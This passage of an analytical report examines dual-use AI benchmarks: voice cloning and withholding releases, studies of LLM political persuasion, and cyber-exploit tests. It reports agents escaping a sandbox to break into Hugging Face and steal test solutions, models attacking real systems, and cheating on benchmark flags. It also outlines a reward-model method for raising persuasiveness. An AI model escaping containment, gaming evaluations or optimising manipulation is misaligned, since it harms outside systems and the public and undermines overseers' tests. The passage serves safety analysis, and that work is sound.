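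Microsoft kept releasing speech models. In December 2025, it published a smaller one that speaks in real time, and it later added experimental voices. In January 2026, it released a model that transcribes speech. Offering prepared voices, like OpenAI's use of actors, is a compromise that gives developers natural speech without an easy way to imitate a particular person.

The two Microsoft cases support the claim that a developer can publish later but cannot take a release back. They do not show that VALL-E 2 would have caused much additional harm, because Microsoft's notice about VibeVoice gives neither the number nor the type of misuses.

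### What the listening tests measure

A parity score does not measure how often a clone would deceive someone. Microsoft asked raters to judge how natural and how similar the clips sounded, but did not ask them to pick out the synthetic ones. A listener can rate a clone highly for similarity and still notice that a machine made it.

More recent tests by developers have the same limitation. For the 2025 paper on speaker similarity, 12 speech experts rated 20 pairs of clips, half in English and half in Mandarin, without knowing which system had made each clip. They scored resemblance from 1 to 5, so the test did not measure how accurately they could spot a fake.

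Li, Guo and colleagues came closer to testing whether listeners accept a clone as the right person. Evaluators heard an original recording, a neutral clone and a clone expressing an emotion. The emotional clone counted as a success only if it still sounded like the same speaker and the emotion was clear. The test used 51 voices, 15 of them from anime and film characters. PilotTTS had a success rate of 88.1% across seven main emotions, including 83.2% for fear and 90.5% for sadness. CosyVoice 3, another open system, scored 80.0% for fear and 96.4% for sadness.

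Those results matter for fraud because someone posing as a relative in trouble needs to sound frightened as well as familiar. But they are only an indirect guide to how many people would believe the caller. The evaluators had the original voice to compare with, which makes differences easier to hear, and they were in no hurry. Someone who gets a call from a "daughter" in distress has to rely on memory, and the telephone line hides some of the faults.

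### Counting fraud

The Biden calls and the misuse of VibeVoice show that people abuse cloned voices, but individual cases cannot show whether withholding reduced the total amount of abuse. Even an accurate count of complaints could understate that total, because a victim who never learns that the voice was synthetic will report an ordinary impersonation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraudsters using cloned voices succeed 1,000 times in one year, and 60% of the victims later realize the voice was a clone and report it, so the authorities receive 600 reports. The next year the clones are better, the fraudsters succeed 2,000 times, and only 25% of the victims realize and report it. Reports fall to 500 although the fraud has doubled. Report totals therefore become less reliable as clones get closer to matching real voices, and a flat total would be poor evidence that withholding had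 worked.

### People who have lost their voices

Withholding also keeps the technology from people who need it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's planned uses for Voice Engine included recreating the voices of patients with sudden or gradual voice loss. Chen and colleagues also hoped to help people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually takes away muscle control.

These patients could communicate with any clear synthetic voice, but they need a clone to sound like themselves, which is a large part of the benefit. A benchmark that measured intelligibility instead of speaker similarity would no longer reward what they want most, so the useful and harmful parts of this target are harder to separate here than for audiobooks.

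Restricted access can serve some patients, but OpenAI's consent rule is hardest on those who have already lost their speech. An old recording could supply the voice sample, but the patient can no longer read the required consent sentence, and the system rejects any departure from the script. OpenAI could make exceptions when a hospital vouches for the patient, whereas a family using an open model needs nobody's permission.

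### How much time withholding bought

Withholding VALL-E 2 cannot have delayed voice fraud in general, because people could already buy cloning services. Judging by the F5-TTS dates, it may have delayed a free, downloadable cloner close to human parity by four to eleven months. That is an upper estimate, since weaker open systems were useful in the meantime. When Chen, Niu and colleagues tested CosyVoice in English, its clones already matched real recordings for naturalness and fell short mainly on similarity and word errors.

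A few months can be valuable if defenders use them. In March 2024, before VALL-E 2 appeared, OpenAI had already told banks to stop using voice checks. A bank that dropped them that summer would have done so before the F5-TTS paper came out, but one that kept them would have been just as vulnerable when the delay ended.

Withholding the model still had some value after the metric and the method were published, because rebuilding one takes data, computing power and some skill, and many people who misuse a finished tool have none of these. But publication let other laboratories catch up at their normal pace. On this evidence, one company withholding a voice cloner delays misuse by months at best when several competent teams are working on the same problem. The delay might have been longer if the open projects had also withheld their models, though no single company could arrange that.

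The stronger case for withholding is that it lets a company control how its model is used. A company that runs the cloner on its own computers can demand consent, add a watermark and close a customer's account. Those controls last as long as the company withholds the model, even after an open rival appears, but they apply only to its own customers.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Investigators could try to trace which systems produced the cloned voices in confirmed frauds. Each system may leave different faults in a recording, so a laboratory could compare each clip with samples from known systems. If most of the clips came from services already on sale before June 2024, withholding stronger models made little difference. If the number of frauds rose soon after a particular open release, and the clips matched that system, the case for withholding would be much stronger.

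Researchers could also repeat the same listening test every year, using voice cloners from different dates. They would play real and cloned voices over a telephone line to people who know the speakers, and ask separately whether each voice is real and whose it is. This would show how much more deception each improvement in the published scores makes possible. If people already believed the clones of early 2024 nearly as often as those of 2026, withholding a better model would have protected very few of them.

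Finally, banks and telephone companies could disclose when and why they stopped relying on voices to verify customers' identities. If many of them did so between OpenAI's warning and the release of the first open voice-cloning models near parity, even a four-month delay was worth having.

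## Can a target's useful part be separated from its harmful part? The evidence from persuasion

People who would cap or replace a hazardous target want to keep what is useful about it. In persuasion, that means keeping clear, informative argument and dropping manipulation and falsehood. Optimists think this is possible because honest advocates and con artists use different methods, so a benchmark could reward only the honest ones. Pessimists reply that a well-chosen fact persuades people whether an honest advocate or a con artist uses it.

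### Measuring a change of opinion

The largest study of the question is by Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested 19 language models on 707 political issues between December 2024 and May 2025. They recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a model that had instructions to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statements again. Conversations could last up to ten turns and took nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is a difference between two averages:

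effect = (final rating after a persuasive conversation) − (final rating in the control group)

The control group is needed because some people change their answers when asked again, whatever happens in between. An average also doesn't show how much each person moved. An effect of 10 points could mean everyone moved by 10, or one person in five moved by 50 and the rest not at all.

The *Science* version of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025) reports 76,977 participants in its abstract. This total covers three experiments, and many people took part in more than one. Hackenburg and colleagues report in the supplement that 42,357 different people took part, so the larger figure counts responses. The repetition should not bias the results, because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random each time.

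A conversation with GPT-4o was more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote. The message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and the conversation moved them by 2.94 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained, which is three to four points if the effect started at about nine.

### Training on the score

Hackenburg and colleagues also used the change of opinion to build a reward model, which is a model that predicts a score so that developers can train or select another model's outputs. It worked in five steps:

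1. The researchers collected 56,283 persuasive conversations, along with each person's opinion before and after.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from a conversation so far, how far the person's opinion would move.
3. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies.
4. The reward model scored every one of them.
5. The participant saw only the reply with the highest predicted effect, answered it, and the process began again.

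Given the conversation so far, the reward model predicts a score for each of 12 possible replies, and the participant sees the reply with the highest score. The persuading model's parameters stay the same.

This selection by predicted score raised the persuasive effect of open-weight models by an average of 2.32 points, from 7.3. Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to about 9. It matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The researchers also trained models to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations, but this added only 0.26 points, which could have been due to chance.

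The reward model helped commercial models less, adding 0.63 points to an average of 9.8. This may be because those models' replies to any one message were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

This is strong evidence that a persuasion metric can be used to increase persuasion cheaply, although the data were expensive to collect because thousands of people had to be paid to hold the conversations. A propagandist who wanted to repeat the work would find the conversation logs more useful than the published scores. Hackenburg and colleagues released their code and summary data but kept the logs private to protect the participants.

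Models can also become more persuasive when nobody appears to be aiming for it. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.50 points. OpenAI had changed the newer version's post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes the behavior of a model already trained on text. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add only 1.59 points. A scoring cap would not prevent such unintended gains.

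### More facts and more errors

In each conversation, the model had one of eight prompts. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or listen at length before arguing. The most effective prompt, to present plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the simple prompt. Moral appeals and extended listening did worse than the simple prompt. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points, despite widespread worry about messages tailored to individuals.

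These results look encouraging for anyone who wants to separate informing from manipulating. People changed their views most when the model gave them something to think about, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion.

Not all of the claims were true. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o that could search the web rated each one's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50 and were counted as accurate. The share was lower under the information prompt, which told the model to persuade with facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it was 62% with that prompt and 78% with other prompts. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

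The table compares other changes the researchers examined. Persuasion is in points on the opinion scale, and accuracy is in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model to open-weight models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training open-weight models on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Replacing the August 2024 GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
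| Telling Llama-3.1-405B to invent its information | −0.73 (could be chance) | −2.51 |

The last row is the most useful for judging whether the two parts can be separated. A model told to invent facts was no more persuasive, which suggests that falsehoods were not what persuaded people. In the rest of the data, false claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. However, the instruction to invent facts produced only slightly more inaccurate claims than the ordinary information prompt, so the result is weak evidence about how persuasive a determined liar would be.

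The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the study, suggests an explanation in *How do AI models persuade?*. A model that keeps adding claims may run out of accurate facts and fall back on weaker material. Figures for the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training fit this idea. Conversations using these combinations contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, in the average conversation. They moved opinions by 15.9 points (26.1 among people who initially disagreed), compared with 9.4 for the average condition.

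Multiplying these figures gives about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones in the most persuasive conversations, compared with roughly 5 and 1 in the average conversation. That is three times as many accurate claims and more than seven times as many inaccurate ones. Around a third of the additional claims were therefore wrong, twice the rate in the average conversation.

We don't know whether that person ended up better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how much they felt they had learned, and those who reported learning more also tended to change their views more. But someone who believes seven false claims may also feel they have learned a lot.

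### Frontier models against campaign advertisements

A later comparison by Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, complicates the finding about facts. It included two experiments with 19,145 participants, in which chatbots argued about whether to raise the American minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should be able to pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

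In the first experiment, some participants watched a real campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds instead of talking to a chatbot. On tuition, the video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the video raised support by 5.9 points and the chatbots by 13.6. The minimum-wage comparison is less reliable because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers estimated its effect from an earlier study and adjusted for differences between the two groups.

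A chatbot also gets more of each person's time. The typical conversation lasted seven turns and included 614 words from the chatbot, several times what anyone could say in a minute. Based on the tuition figures, about 665 conversations would win as many supporters as 1,000 viewings of the video. Campaigns can buy viewings easily, but Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold a long political discussion with a chatbot unless they were paid.

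The second experiment tested newer models in November 2025. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, following either a plain instruction to persuade or an information prompt. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the share of people who agreed with the chatbot.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
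| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Asking for facts nearly halved GPT-5's effect. GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller drop in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7, so the decline was probably not just chance in one model's results. The gains for Claude and Grok are less certain because the November figures have wide margins of error. In the first experiment, where the margins were narrower, the information prompt added less than a point for either company's model.

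To look for an explanation, Chen, Kalla and Le had a language model rate 4,790 conversations on their use of ten strategies. People's views did not shift noticeably more in conversations with more explicit sources and numbers. They did shift more in conversations with more calls to action, such as a suggestion to sign a petition, and GPT-5 made far more of these under the plain prompt. The researchers caution that these are only correlations. A chatbot may suggest a petition because the person has already been persuaded.

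In the same analysis, people changed their views less when a chatbot acknowledged uncertainty or trade-offs. The human checker and the model agreed less closely on this strategy than on most others, so the result needs confirming. If it holds, a persuasion score gives developers a reason to leave out caveats, even if the model's remaining statements are all true.

In a related study of elections in three countries, Lin and colleagues found that models persuaded people mainly with relevant facts and evidence. The study's abstract, reproduced in *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*, also reports that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Lin and colleagues tested the importance of facts by forbidding models to use them. Chen, Kalla and Le object that such a ban might make a model worse at conversation in general, so a drop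 in persuasion would not show that the facts had persuaded people.

In these studies, facts were a major source of persuasion for the models of 2024 and early 2025, but GPT-5 could persuade people at least as well without emphasizing facts. Benchmark designers therefore cannot assume that a persuasive model is informative.

### Conversations that correct false beliefs

Persuasion and accuracy can also improve together. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, point to experiments by Cornell University and MIT researchers in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A more persuasive chatbot is more useful in this case, because doubting the theory more brings a person closer to the truth.

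Hackenburg and colleagues also found that, among open-weight models given the same post-training, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by nearly five percentage points without measurably reducing persuasion. The fall in accuracy therefore came from particular methods, and developers might be able to avoid it.

A benchmark could measure movement towards the truth directly. Suppose b is a person's belief in a statement before the conversation, a is their belief afterwards, and t is 100 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

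correction = |b − t| − |a − t|

If someone's belief in a false statement falls from 70 to 50, the correction is 20. If it rises from 70 to 90, the correction is −20. An ordinary persuasion score would give the chatbot 20 points in both cases, provided it had argued for the side the person moved towards.

This formula needs a known answer, so it suits conspiracy theories and medical myths much better than political questions such as whether the minimum wage should be $15. A benchmark could test beliefs about the likely effects of a higher wage, but economists disagree about some of those effects, and people who agree on all of them may still want different policies.

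In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers had the chatbot argue for the true side, which also leaves open what would happen if someone gave it the opposite instruction. A chatbot that patiently answers each of a person's reasons for doubting the moon landings might be just as good at answering someone else's reasons for accepting them.

### How developers treat persuasion

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a potentially catastrophic capability. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. A model would have reached the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest.

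OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead handle it through its rules for model behaviour, a restriction on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework now covers only risks that are measurable, severe, and have a plausible route to severe harm. The risk must also be new, in that nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, such as labels that record where a piece of content came from.

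Several outside experts objected to the change. Goldman and Kahn quote Oren Etzioni, founder of an organization that helps people identify manipulated media, calling it "a mistake" given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be far more dangerous to children or people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies dropping risks from their frameworks just as their models came close to posing them.

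Mowshowitz (thezvi) made the most detailed criticism in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He concluded that persuasion could have failed only the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable, and he thought OpenAI had applied it wrongly. People who have been persuaded may no longer want to undo the harm, so a problem that looks reversible could become permanent. He also argued that a preparedness framework should track risks well before they become serious.

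One safety researcher at another organization defended OpenAI, telling Goldman and Kahn that it was reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. He said that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

The Levers study measured opinion change quite precisely, which weakens the claim that persuasion can't be measured. But it required tens of thousands of paid participants, and OpenAI wants evaluations that it can run automatically on frequent releases. The study also measured shifts of opinion on ordinary policies, and no one has established how large a shift would amount to a severe harm.

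OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It defines three capability levels for cyber offense but none for manipulation, and calls the company's approach to manipulation "exploratory". OpenAI still thinks monitoring after release is often a better defense than testing beforehand.

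Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities for which its safety framework sets warning levels. The new level applies to models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing additional harm on a severe scale. Google avoided treating all persuasion as dangerous by tying the threshold to the setting and the resulting harm, but examiners have to judge what a measured change of opinion would do outside the test.

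Unlike a capability score, monitoring can take account of purpose. An investigator can see that 500 accounts are sending voters the same argument, whereas a benchmark shows only that the argument works. But OpenAI can monitor only its own customers, not someone running Llama-3.1-8B with a reward model on their own machine. The models themselves also seldom refuse this kind of request. In the two experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, a chatbot declined to take its assigned side in only one conversation. Kowal and colleagues, whose test counts attempts to persuade, found refusals mostly on much more extreme topics.

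### Counting only accurate persuasion

One obvious fix is to give a model credit for changing minds only to the extent that it tells the truth. The simplest way is to multiply the persuasive effect by the share of claims that are accurate. On the Levers figures, the most persuasive conditions would score 15.9 × 0.70, or 11.1, and the average condition would score 9.4 × 0.84, or 7.9, so the chatbot that told people seven falsehoods would still score well above the average one.

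A strict threshold would work better. A benchmark could ignore any change of opinion unless at least 95% of the claims in the conversation were accurate, so developers would have to fix the errors before they could gain from more persuasion. But a chatbot that made no checkable claims would pass automatically. Developers could then raise their scores with moral appeals, flattery and calls to action, and GPT-5's results suggest this could work. To prevent that, the benchmark would also have to require a minimum amount of relevant information.

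True statements can also mislead. A chatbot arguing against a vaccine could list its real side effects without mentioning that they are rare, and a fact-checker checking each claim separately would pass them all. This could happen in practice because hedging may be penalized. A better check would test what the listener knows at the end, with questions that cover the strongest evidence on both sides. A person who had heard only about side effects would do badly when asked how often they occur.

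The checker would also become a target. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automatic checker on conversations that had already ended, so no model could adapt to it. If developers trained models against the same checker, the models might learn to prefer claims it tends to accept, or to phrase doubtful ones too vaguely for it to judge. The benchmark's organizers would also need to balance the positions it covers, because models made more errors when arguing for right-wing candidates. Otherwise a model could improve its score by becoming less persuasive for one political side.

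Even a perfect accuracy rule would leave most of the dual-use problem in place, so the target would remain hazardous. A foreign government that wants to weaken support for an alliance can find plenty of true and unflattering facts about it. A model that presents those facts persuasively to a million people gives that government influence, and whoever controls the most persuasive model has an advantage over equally honest rivals. An accuracy rule is still worth having because it deals with the falsehoods that come with optimizing for persuasion, which harm listeners even when the persuader means well.

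The useful part of persuasion can therefore be only partly separated from the harmful part. Developers can probably reduce a model's false claims without making it much less persuasive, and benchmark builders can measure that. It is much less clear that developers can reward a model for explaining things convincingly without also making it better at producing propaganda.

### A test of how far the skill transfers

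An experiment could measure this directly. Researchers would train three versions of one open-weight model, each with a different reward. The first would reward any change of opinion, the second only changes achieved with accurate claims, and the third listeners' scores on a quiz covering both sides. The researchers would then remove any refusals and have each version argue for a set of true statements and a set of false ones. The false statements should be harmless, such as an invented history of a kitchen gadget, and participants should learn the truth afterwards. The researchers should also supply the false arguments, since Llama-3.1-405B invented so little when told to.

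For each version, they would compare the improvement over the original model in the two tasks:

transfer = (gain in persuading people of falsehoods) / (gain in persuading people of truths)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model moves people 6 points towards either truths or falsehoods. If a trained version moves them 10 points towards truths and 7 towards falsehoods, the gains are 4 and 1, so the transfer is 1/4, or 0.25. If it moves them 10 points towards either, the transfer is 1, and the reward has improved the harmful skill as much as the useful one.

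A low figure for the second or third version would be good evidence for replacing the target, especially if it held when the researchers repeated the test with one-sided but true arguments and questioned the listeners again a month later. If the figures for all three versions were close to 1, changing the metric would make chatbots more truthful for honest users but would not limit what a propagandist could do with them. Benchmark builders would then have to decide whether better public information justified making propagandists more capable, and controlling who can use the models would matter more than the choice of metric.

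## Does testing at full strength protect more than it endangers? The evidence from cyber exploits

A hacking test can harm people who never agreed to take part, because the agent is told to break into something and may break into real systems if it gets out of the test environment. A persuasion experiment can mislead people too, but they are volunteers, and the researchers can tell them the truth afterwards.

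Supporters of these tests argue that a result is useful only if testers switch off the filters that normally block harmful requests and give the model plenty of time and good tools. Otherwise they learn what an ordinary customer can do with the model, but not what a skilled jailbreaker or someone who stole the model could do. Critics reply that a model in that state is as dangerous as it will ever be. Both sides are right, so they disagree about whether the knowledge is worth the danger.

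### What ExploitGym measures

ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has been at the centre of this dispute since a test that used it went wrong in July 2026. It contains 898 real flaws. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs such as video players, 185 are in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and 193 are in the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls everything else.

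The agent receives the program's code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into a working exploit. To prove the exploit works, it must submit a hidden string of text, called a flag, which it can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. A second model reads the record of the attempt and checks that the agent used the assigned flaw and not an easier one.

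Testers can also switch on or off the standard defences that modern systems use to make flaws hard to exploit. In the May 2026 results, agents had two hours per task and faced no such defences. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful attempts with the defences on. The table gives the number of exploits by the two best models with the defences off, then on.

| Model | Ordinary programs | Browser engine | Linux kernel | Total |
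|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 / 25 | 38 / 17 | 12 / 3 | 157 / 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 / 10 | 27 / 3 | 22 / 8 | 120 / 21 |

The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's. That is a good result for decades of security research, but 45 working exploits against protected software is still a lot for one model working alone. GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks with the defences off, and none of the other four models solved more than 15.

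Wang and colleagues treat a higher score as a sign of risk rather than of a better model. They also advise against treating the models' current unreliability as a lasting guarantee of safety.

### What a weaker test would miss

Wang and colleagues had permission from OpenAI and Anthropic to run the models without the companies' usual filters. When they switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits. In 88.2% of the tasks, the filters stopped it before it had taken any action.

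The same model therefore scores 120 or 0, depending on the filters. The zero suggests that the filters work, but anyone who relied on it alone would not know what the model could do without them.

A test can also underestimate a model that stops trying too soon. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often concluded early that a flaw could not be exploited. Time limits can also lead to underestimates. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after two hours. The shorter limit therefore hid more of the stronger model's ability.

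Persistence is useful to the testers for this reason, but it was also one of the main causes of the July break-in.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. Agents running these models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they expected to find solutions to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on July 21, five days after Hugging Face reported an intrusion. It said it had run the test without its production filters to estimate the models' maximum ability.

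The research model carried out most of the break-in. Agents running Sol also copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the agents used a test system that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

OpenAI's August review, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), found that the break-in had not improved the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the correct flag, which they had obtained by cheating. But some had learned from the ExploitGym paper and code online that the official benchmark also checks how an agent got its flag, so they kept looking for genuine solutions. OpenAI's own version of the grader did not include that check.

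This complicates the choice between publishing a benchmark and withholding part of it. The public code made it easier for the agents to cheat, the public paper gave them a reason to continue, and the private solutions gave them something to steal. A team that withholds reference solutions from a hacking test now has to protect them from the models taking the test.

The difficulty of the tasks also contributed. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some may have no solution. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that the agents behind the incident had used an extremely large amount of reasoning. OpenAI could have left out the unsolved tasks, but testers need some very hard tasks to detect a much stronger model.

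Not every agent took part. Some described the activity as unethical or as hacking in their written reasoning, and declined to join in.

### Which safeguards were off

OpenAI had left off more safeguards than it needed to. A filter that blocks exploit-writing has to be off, because it would reduce the score to zero, but a monitor for attacks on outside systems does not interfere with a legitimate attempt at the task. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs, but not on these tests. It later concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

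OpenAI also reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses with its models in ChatGPT. In that set-up, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI does not report how the change affected the number of tasks they solved. If that number hardly fell, OpenAI took most of the risk in the July test for no benefit.

There had been earlier warnings. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. When a related security problem arose in early July, the people who handled it did not know how significant the May incident was, and the tests resumed after repairs.

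OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly. It now monitors the written reasoning of every model at least as capable as Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or testing. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an updated version of ExploitGym has 869 tasks and keeps agents offline throughout.

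These are one company's voluntary measures. On July 23, members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that cites the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill requires companies to report certain serious events only when they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Even a serious break-in might not have to be reported if it began during a structured test. The draft dates from before the incident became public, which may explain the gap.

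### Testing for the same behaviour

The incident also led to OpenAI's test of whether Sol and GPT-6 Astra would attack the systems around a task. The company took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag in those systems. An agent could reach this flag only by attacking something outside its assignment.

The figures vary for Sol, which had no production safeguards in this test. OpenAI first reported 56%, the system card gives 55.4% at the highest reasoning effort, and the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48.2%. Astra's figure is zero in every account, and it solved 1.3% of these very hard tasks honestly.

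The zero is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The system card warns that the test covers only two planted systems. A rare behaviour can fail to appear by chance. A model that attacked the surrounding systems in 1% of runs would have a 37% chance of completing 100 independent runs without an attack. A laboratory that runs tens of thousands of tests needs a rate far below 1%.

### Similar incidents at other companies

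Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

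OpenAI's agents had to defeat the barriers around them, but Anthropic's models already had an open internet connection. Better-behaved models would help in both cases, but the second also calls for a routine check before each test that the machines are offline. Break-ins at four companies make it hard to dismiss the July incident as one laboratory's bad luck.

### How quickly the targets fall

Testers take these risks to learn what models can do, but what they learn goes out of date quickly. The table compares OpenAI's Sol with Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The last row comes from Irregular, an outside security laboratory whose FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware.

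| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in a browser engine | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, newer flaws | Exploit 20 flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws in three kinds of software | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real systems, sometimes through unknown flaws | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

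Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest level of reasoning effort that OpenAI tried, so the benchmark can no longer measure improvement. Some of that score may come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one that was already public, and succeeded with that.

OpenAI built the set of newer flaws to check for this problem, since Astra could not have seen them in training. But the fall from 100% to 39% also reflects differences between the two tests. The original benchmark gives partial credit and combines five attempts, while the newer one counts only complete exploits, and some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit completely. Sol's 5.5% is also too low, because the test limited how many steps a model could take. With looser limits, Sol scored 11.5%, so Astra's score was between three and four times as high.

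The ExploitGym scores are not directly comparable with those from May, because OpenAI removed the time limit and used the updated benchmark.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September, success on FrontierCyber had risen from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any in the most difficult class. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts did. With up to 64 helper agents, Astra broke into a widely used browser in 29 hours, though that version lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. How much effort testers allow can evidently change the conclusion as well as the score.

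### Zero Energy

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had been through a security review and nobody had deliberately planted a way in, so an agent had to find its own route, as it would in a real company.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, broke into the network on all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. GPT-6 Astra also beat the network (Kovacs, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, 2026), but GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*,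 2026).

Twelve successes in a row suggest the model is reliable, since a model that broke in 78% of the time would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of doing this. But all 12 attempts were on one network, with no security staff watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that apply to the public version. A real company with alert defenders would be harder to break into, though nobody knows by how much.

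The result did prompt a public warning. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported the next day that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was telling organizations to reassess their resilience. A test with the safeguards on would have given the agency much less reason to issue that warning.

### When a pass involves cheating

A high score is a useful warning only if it means what the testers think it means. One audit of a cyber benchmark found that 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. If s is the reported pass rate and c is the share of passes that involved cheating, the honest pass rate is:

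honest rate = s × (1 − c)

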